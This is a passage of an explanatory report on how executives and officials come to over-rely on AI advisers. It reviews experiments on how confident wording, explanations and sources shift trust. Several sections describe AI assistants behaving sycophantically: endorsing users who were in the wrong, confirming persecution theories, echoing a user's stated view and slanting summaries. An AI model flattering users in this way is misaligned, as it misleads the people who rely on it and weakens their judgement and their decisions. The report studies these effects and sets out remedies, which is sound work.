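The comparison is weaker in other respects. Bryson notes that a chatbot may name a source that it didn't use to produce its answer. Assistants that search the web retrieve the pages they cite, but they can still misreport them. Several models may also be less independent than several people. The three models that Spiro tested on forecasts made very similar errors. All three came from US companies, however, and Bryson's advice to use models from different countries might reduce the overlap. Human advisers also have something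 to lose. A parliament can question them, a minister can dismiss them, and they can resign in protest before a bad decision takes effect.

Lee also asked Bryson how anyone can tell whether a president remains in control or is simply endorsing a machine's conclusion. She answered that there is no simple way to monitor this, and that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is that others can hold them to account. She sees this as a problem for anyone with power, with or without AI, which shifts the focus from the chatbot to the people around the leader. In Confluent's survey, 65% of leaders said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI. The survey is small and commercial, but if the result is roughly right, AI may be weakening the check that Bryson considers most important.

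However, accountability doesn't automatically make people use advice well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Shortly after the election, they went back to their old habits.

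The judges' incentives probably explain this. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and that person commits a violent crime, an opponent can use the case in a campaign. If the judge jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody will know. Following the advice to detain is therefore safer for the judge, whether or not it is the better decision. A legal duty to keep a human in charge would not change that. An executive who overrules a model and loses money may face similar blame, because the rejected advice is in writing. An executive who makes a bad acquisition on a model's advice can tell the board that the analysis supported it.

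## How an assistant's behaviour changes the trust placed in it

The way an AI assistant writes affects how convincing its analysis looks to a board. Researchers have varied features of an answer, such as its confidence, sources or agreement with the user, and measured how much people relied on it.

### Confidence and doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, that were right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, the researchers opened half the answers with either a first-person expression of doubt ("I'm not sure, but") or an impersonal one ("It's unclear, but"). Everyone could search the web.

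| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person undid nearly half the harm from its wrong answers and did no harm when it was right. The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong, and it seems to have worked by making people more careful in general. People without AI still did best overall. They said they had used their own web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people whose AI never expressed doubt.

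The group that saw the system express doubt in the first person was also less willing to use it (2.91 out of 5) than the group that saw no doubt (3.25). This gives companies that sell subscriptions a reason to prefer confident wording.

Small differences in wording, such as "sure" instead of "confident", may also affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They never relied on answers beginning "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

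### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Answer included | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
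|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them in both cases. By these figures, people do best with explanations and sources together if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, and with sources alone if it is right less often. An executive would therefore benefit from explanations when the model is usually right, but may be better off without them on questions where its record is poor or unknown.

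Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, and no group worked without AI, so the low scores in the last column don't measure how much harm the AI did. The sources were also real and mostly relevant, which is not always true of the links a model supplies. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although the people who clicked may have been more careful.

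Explanations also discouraged questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but only 28% if the answer included an explanation. A board may likewise ask fewer questions about a well-argued memo.

Some of the assistant's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share closer to half. When the assistant's answer was wrong, people were right 30% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time if it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, so part of the gap may come from those particular questions.

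The effect of length alone is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, but their own experiment compared answers with and without explanations, so length and content changed together.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe how companies usually train an assistant on human feedback. A company first trains a reward model on people's preferences between answers, much as Bao and colleagues did with scientists' preferences between hypotheses. It then uses the reward model's scores to reward the assistant.

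If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, that reward model's formula scores the agreeable answer only 0.2 points higher. But training pushes the assistant towards whichever answer scores higher, so a slight preference among people can become a strong habit in the assistant, even if nobody wants an assistant that flatters them.

The problem is probably worse for the questions leaders ask. A person comparing two opinions on a merger can't check either, so agreement and style will influence the choice more than they would with two answers to a sum, where the person can see which is right and will usually prefer it even if it is unwelcome. The same training may also contribute to models' reluctance to propose null hypotheses.

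Companies now also use other training methods, but Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central. They point out that most of this feedback records what people like right after reading an answer, not what they think of it a year later.

### What agreement does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

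The rate for general advice covers only answers that clearly took a side, which the typical model gave to fewer than a third of those questions. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look more agreeable than people. But 51% is a lot of disagreement, and the result held when other people judged the posts. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

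In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers made either agreeable or critical. Those who used the agreeable model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

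Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the study that they deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Greater certainty was therefore not always a mistake, but it came from the model's instructions rather than the facts of the dispute. The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the critical model making people less certain.

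According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated agreeable models as just as objective as the others and did not seem to notice the difference. The agreeable models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years, the model wrote that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Consultants write in much the same tone, and an executive may mistake it for a sign of independent judgement.

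A warning that an AI wrote the advice would probably do little to reduce its influence. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its agreement with them influenced them just as much. A friendly or machine-like tone made no detectable difference to their judgement either.

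In their preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report similar effects on political opinions from three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. They conclude that people prefer sycophantic AI and fail to recognise it as sycophantic, which may make them more extreme in their attitudes and overconfident. PsyPost reported another result in its headline, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, which should worry anyone who advises chief executives.

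These experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that agreeable AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If the effect extends to work, a finance director who raises objections may come to seem more tiresome, but the studies didn't test that.

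### A question that contains its answer

A model can agree with an opinion that a user only implies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" The user is likely to get an affirming answer, and would also get one after asking whether films are getting shorter.

The same thing can happen with an acquisition. Suppose a competitor is for sale at $500 million, the finance department values it at $400 million, and merging the two sales teams would save $15 million a year. If the chief executive wants the deal and asks how to persuade a cautious board to take a rare opportunity, the assistant suggests presenting the savings as a reason to pay more than the valuation. If the chief executive dislikes the deal and asks how to explain to the board that a banker is pushing the company to overpay,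 the assistant suggests pointing out that the savings would take nearly seven years to cover the extra $100 million.

Both memos are accurate and do what the executives asked. An executive would be mistaken, though, to later treat the memo as an independent opinion on whether the deal is good, because neither executive asked for one.

Asking directly for a recommendation helps only if the wording of the question doesn't determine the answer. Suppose half of such deals are good and that, asked neutrally, a model recommends 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A recommendation to buy then raises the chance that a deal is good from 50% to 73%. If an enthusiastic question raises those rates to 90% and 80%, the same recommendation raises the chance only to 53%. Advice against the deal in response to the enthusiastic question would be much more informative than advice to buy, because it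 would lower the chance to 33%.

An executive can test for this by asking again in a new conversation with the opposite slant. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence about the deal. A more detailed prompt may also help. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found average susceptibility rates from 17.8% to 57.3%. Bias tended to be lower in larger models and with more detailed prompts, but every model showed some.

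### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also influence a decision without being asked for its opinion. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that 26% of model-written summaries differed in sentiment from the original text. About 10% gave too much weight to the beginning of the text, which is a problem if the risks in a board paper are on the last page.

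UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports on a study in which 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

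The experiment used summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that only about 1% to 2% of summaries of Amazon reviews changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The models were also small or old.

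Some of the changes may not be errors. One reviewer praised a tablet at length before deciding to return it. The researchers' classifier called the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary correctly reported the return. The experiment still shows that a bad summary can change a decision, and a director who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is bad.

### Mistaken beliefs about what an AI would choose

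People may also trust an assistant because they think it would choose as they do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make nine choices about risk, delay, generosity and cooperation. Participants then predicted what an AI would choose for a user, and earned a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice. The table shows three of the nine choices.

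| Problem | People's choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On all nine problems, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI, so those who bet more expected it to bet more. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict any better.

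He and colleagues show mathematically that such beliefs lead people to delegate too much, and that a better AI can make this worse. Suppose an executive who sets budgets by habit is typically $10 million away from the ideal figure. An AI would be $21 million away, but the executive thinks it would be only half that, $10.5 million, and so doesn't use it. A new version would be $19 million away. The executive expects it to be $9.5 million away, lets it set the budget, and ends up $9 million further from the ideal than before.

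GPT-4o had no information about the participants' preferences and had to answer without reasoning first. An executive can tell a model how much risk the company will accept, which should reduce the mismatch. But people who assume the model already shares their attitude to risk have little reason to mention it.

### Signs of weakened judgement in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude. They used an automated tool that rates and groups conversations while protecting users' privacy. It looked for conversations that could

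- lead users to false beliefs,
- replace their moral judgement with the model's,
- lead them to hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases daily. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In some, the model confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some of those users later regretted it, including one who wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

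The rates measure potential for harm, because the researchers usually could not see what users did after a conversation. A single conversation also cannot show whether someone's judgement weakens over months. The data come from consumer accounts, so they are weak evidence about executives, whose companies often have separate business accounts.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreeable models, and suggests that training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier response higher. The share of user-rated conversations that had moderate or severe risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who submit ratings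 may have changed.

### When caution makes a model less useful

A developer could respond to all this by making its model hedge more or refuse to recommend anything, but that would have drawbacks too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, one group of people saw impersonal doubt on some of the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, they were right 48% of the time if its answer expressed doubt and 33% if it didn't. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83%. By these rough figures, adding doubt to an answer helps only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. If a model hedged everything, people would mostly reject good advice or learn to ignore the hedging.

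Competent leaders may lose more than most from a more timid assistant. In the Kenyan trial, the owners who had been doing well seem to have gained from the assistant's suggestions because they could choose among them, and a more timid assistant would have given them fewer. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't treat deference as harmful in itself. By their definition, an executive loses nothing by following a model's recommendation if it leaves them with accurate beliefs and fits their values.

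Developers describe how they want their models to behave in documents called model specifications or constitutions, which they often use to generate training data. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including human agency. If a chief executive asks whether to buy a competitor, that value could support either withholding a recommendation, which leaves the decision with the executive, or giving a frank one that the executive is free to reject.

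A model can be frank without being agreeable. It can advise against the purchase and add that its valuation depends on whether the engineers stay, which it can't know. The executive then knows what to find out next, which they wouldn't learn from an "I'm not sure" in front of the whole answer. The experiments on doubt tested only this vaguer kind of doubt. Some researchers are instead trying assistants designed to make people think before they accept an answer.

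## Ways to reduce over-reliance and how well they have worked

In the first trial with doctors in Pakistan, flawed advice greatly worsened the doctors' performance even though all of them had trained in using AI. The same team then tried adding a signal to the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases to diagnose. The doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw a two-part nudge.

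Qazi and colleagues describe both parts in the trial's registration. The first was a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which showed its accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

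The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be very small or quite large. If the nudge made no difference on the three sound recommendations, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points, which is roughly half the loss estimated from the first trial. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different models.

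The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked. The traffic light also gave doctors new information, in effect a second opinion from three models. Those models may have detected the errors easily because the researchers had planted them. They could be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes, especially since one of the three was the model that gave the advice.

The nudge is one of the quickest remedies to use, since a doctor can read it in seconds. But an executive would struggle to copy it because nobody knows how often ChatGPT is right about acquisitions. Without that information, there is no accuracy figure to show at the top of the screen and no sensible threshold for a red light.

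### Warnings

Warning people about AI errors does not require a second model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

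In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than a group that worked without it from the start. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so the AI had little to offer. Neither a warning nor general training identifies which answers are wrong, and training did not help the BCG consultants on the misleading case.

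### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people when they make a decision, so that they think about it instead of accepting the first answer they see. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to click a button to see its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. For comparison, others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

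| Group | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that forcing makes more sense for an unfamiliar acquisition than for routine work that a model nearly always gets right.

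Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also said they trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it often, but chance could explain those two differences. Across all the designs, people tended to do worse when they got wrong advice from systems they liked and trusted more. A company that chose its software by user ratings might therefore pick a version that protects its staff less from wrong advice. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon demanding systems but thinks professionals in high-stakes fields may accept them.

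The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether writing an answer first works better than waiting. Forcing also doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the field, mentions research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

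### Answering before or after the AI

In a trial with 70 US doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first. They customised GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Doctors scored 75% with only conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16).

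The AI in this trial scored nearly 90% working alone, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so doctors had more to gain by following it than by resisting it. This is why the result seems to contradict the case for writing an answer first. Writing an answer first protects people mainly when the advice is wrong, and it can also make them hold on to their own mistakes.

Everett and colleagues also found in the transcripts that the AI often repeated doctors' diagnoses when it was supposed to offer a second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered without seeing a doctor's view, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same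 case 3% of the time.

The same thing happens outside medicine. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 common decision problems from economics and related fields. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. The researchers also had a second version, which they had told to be more sycophantic, but this figure does not include it. It therefore makes sense for users to write down their view first but keep it out of the prompt.

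### Explanations that people can check

Explanations made people follow wrong answers more often in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, though only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a person can check a route drawn on a map much faster than they can find the shortest route themselves.

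*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, in experiments on finding shortest paths (264 people) and correcting text (210 people). Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so making people work harder was not an advantage in itself.

More analysis doesn't help if people can't easily check it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding LLM-written analysis to predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether the analysis appeared all at once or step by step. In the experiment on used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues found that people correctly chose whether to follow the AI 61.8% of the time when they saw only its overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw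 explanations and separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. They improved because they followed the AI more often, not because they caught more of its errors. Across all versions, people rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They would have done better by accepting all of it, which would have been the right choice 75% of the time.

### An assistant that asks questions

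An assistant could also help people reason without giving them an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research consultancy, tested this in August 2025 on adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses answers from 3,793 people in four groups. The first group had no AI, the second could open an assistant if they wanted to, and the third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their assistant was told to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. All three groups with AI used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

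Four tasks tested well-known biases:

- **Sunk costs.** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then received a free offer of a better one. Without AI, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 points higher if they had already paid $300 than if they had paid $30. With required use of the ordinary assistant, the gap was 16 points.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes. Without AI, people were 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger had missed a flight than if the trip had gone well. With required use, the gap fell to 10 points.
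- **Anchoring.** People saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before estimating daily births in the US. The higher number raised the typical estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with required use.
- **Decoys.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of print and online. For half of them, BIT added a print-only subscription at the bundle's price, which made the bundle look like a bargain. This cut the share choosing the cheap option by about 10 points without AI and 30 points with required use.

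The ordinary assistant reduced three biases and increased the fourth. On the decoy task, it could explain the trick correctly and still recommend the expensive bundle. Its success with anchoring may have little to do with better reasoning, because a model can supply the answer, about 9,900 births a day, from its training data.

The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. It made people more consistent in a fifth task, which asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a train or by pushing someone in front of it. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since there are serious moral arguments for treating the two cases differently.

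BIT then removed the assistants and gave everyone new problems about sunk costs and decoys. People who had used AI did no better than people who had not, so the benefits did not appear to carry over. One short session may have been too little to learn from, but the result gives no reason to assume that talking through one acquisition with an assistant will improve an executive's next decision made without it.

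All these results are less certain than the large sample suggests. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey attentively, compared with 70% of those required to use the ordinary assistant and 65% of those with the reflective one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse. The typical person took about six minutes without AI and nearly ten when required to use it, and many of those who left evidently didn't think the extra time was worthwhile.

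### Critics and group discussion

Companies sometimes ask someone to argue against a plan, but people often argue weakly for a view they don't hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an LLM played this role for groups that were predicting risks. The LLM led the groups to look at the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. However, researchers could check the answers to these tasks, which isn't possible for most acquisition decisions.

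*Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025) is the registration of a more direct test. Participants judge an idea with a chatbot that is supportive, critical, balanced or ordinary, and some of them also rate the idea before the conversation. The plan was to collect 800 evaluations from people who work in the idea's field and 150 from business students. The registration listed no results when it was last updated in October 2025. The design could show whether a critical chatbot changes people's minds more than a supportive one, but one of its main measures is how closely each rating matches the group's average, which does not measure whether the idea succeeds.

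Asking several AI advisers is another way to get disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on a panel of AI advisers when its members agreed. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

The evidence for discussion among people is also thin. Talking to peers worked better than using ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment, but pairs did no better than individuals in the flight simulator. People are probably more likely to bring different information to a discussion if they write down their own views before anyone speaks.

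### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

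The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives doctors two minutes per case can cause over-reliance even if the software is well designed.

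Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Having people check separately may work better than pairing them did in the flight simulator, where they flew together.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, systems already in use before those dates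 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Ordinary use by a board or a minister falls outside Article 14. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the high-risk uses, which include choosing job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, assessing credit, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. General advice on business strategy or government policy is not on the list. An agency that uses AI to decide whether a family qualifies for housing support will have to follow the rules, but a minister who asks a chatbot whether to abolish the support will not, even though that decision could affect far more families.

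A broader duty to promote knowledge of AI also covers companies that use it for ordinary work. White & Case note that the amendment weakened this duty too. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support staff knowledge.

Company law is more relevant to directors, but its rules on advice were written for human advisers. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on a person they reasonably believe to be an expert and have selected with reasonable care. A chatbot is not obviously a person under this rule, so a director who relies on one directly may not be protected. A director who relies on a banker has a stronger claim to protection, even if the banker used a chatbot. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. They can take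 advice, but they remain responsible for deciding whether to follow it. A written record of what the directors checked would help show that they took care, whether a person or a chatbot advised them.

### An acquisition decision, step by step

The procedure below combines several of these remedies. None of the experiments tested it as a whole, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | Experimental support |
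|---|---|
| Write down a view before reading AI advice | Mixed: people followed fewer wrong suggestions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but answering first brought no overall gain for the doctors studied by Everett and colleagues |
| Keep that view from the assistant | Good evidence that assistants lean towards a user's view, but no direct test of whether hiding it improves decisions |
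| Ask for separate cases for and against | Indirect, from AI critics on tasks with known answers |
| Check the two facts that matter most | Indirect, from explanations and sources that people could check |
| Review the forecasts later | Immediate feedback and payment helped people solving puzzles; no test over years |

In the earlier example, the competitor's price is $500 million, the finance department values it at $400 million, and merging the sales teams would save $15 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings, if permanent, are worth $150 million today. The competitor is therefore worth $550 million to this buyer, $50 million more than the price.

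Before reading any AI memo, each director privately writes down a value for the competitor, the chance that the savings will be achieved, and what discovery would change their mind. If one director writes $480 million and 50% but later argues for $550 million, the others can ask what new fact justifies the change. This takes each director perhaps an hour and gives the company a record of how much the AI's advice changed the directors' views.

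An employee then gives the same documents to an assistant in two new conversations, without mentioning anyone's opinion. In the first, the employee asks for the strongest case for buying, and in the second, the strongest case against. In the case for buying, the assistant emphasises the savings. In the case against, it points out that customers may leave when their usual salespeople do, and that one customer, which accounts for $80 million of the competitor's value, may be free to cancel its contract if the company is sold.

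Both cases will probably read well because the assistant wrote each of them on request, so the directors shouldn't vote for the more persuasive one. The cases are mainly useful for finding facts to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for hearing more than the model's own opinion. People who questioned an LLM moved towards its initial guess less often when the guess was wrong, plausibly because the model sometimes argued for the right answer anyway.

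The most important facts are those that could reverse the decision. The savings have to reach $10 million a year to justify the price. If they are only $9 million, the competitor is worth $490 million and the purchase loses money. If the savings are right but the large customer leaves, the value falls to $470 million. A $2 million mistake in the value of an office lease would not reverse the decision, even if it were easier to find.

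A lawyer therefore reads the customer's contract, and the head of sales lists the jobs that would be cut and the customers each person looks after. Both work from the original records rather than the assistant's summary, which may have left something out. They also report anything important that neither AI case mentioned. If the lawyer finds that the customer can cancel, the board can make the purchase conditional on a new contract or offer less. Some questions, such as how a rival will respond, will remain open however long the board studies them.

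Finally, the board records a few forecasts with probabilities, such as an 85% chance that the large customer stays for a year and a 70% chance that the savings reach $10 million by the second year. It also records the assistant's predictions. The board can learn very little about the quality of the advice from the overall success of one deal, but ten such forecasts from each of several deals would begin to show whose predictions to trust.

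The directors should reread these records before discussing how the deal turned out. In BIT's taxi task, one missed flight turned many people against the more reliable route, and a board can make the same mistake about an adviser after one bad acquisition.
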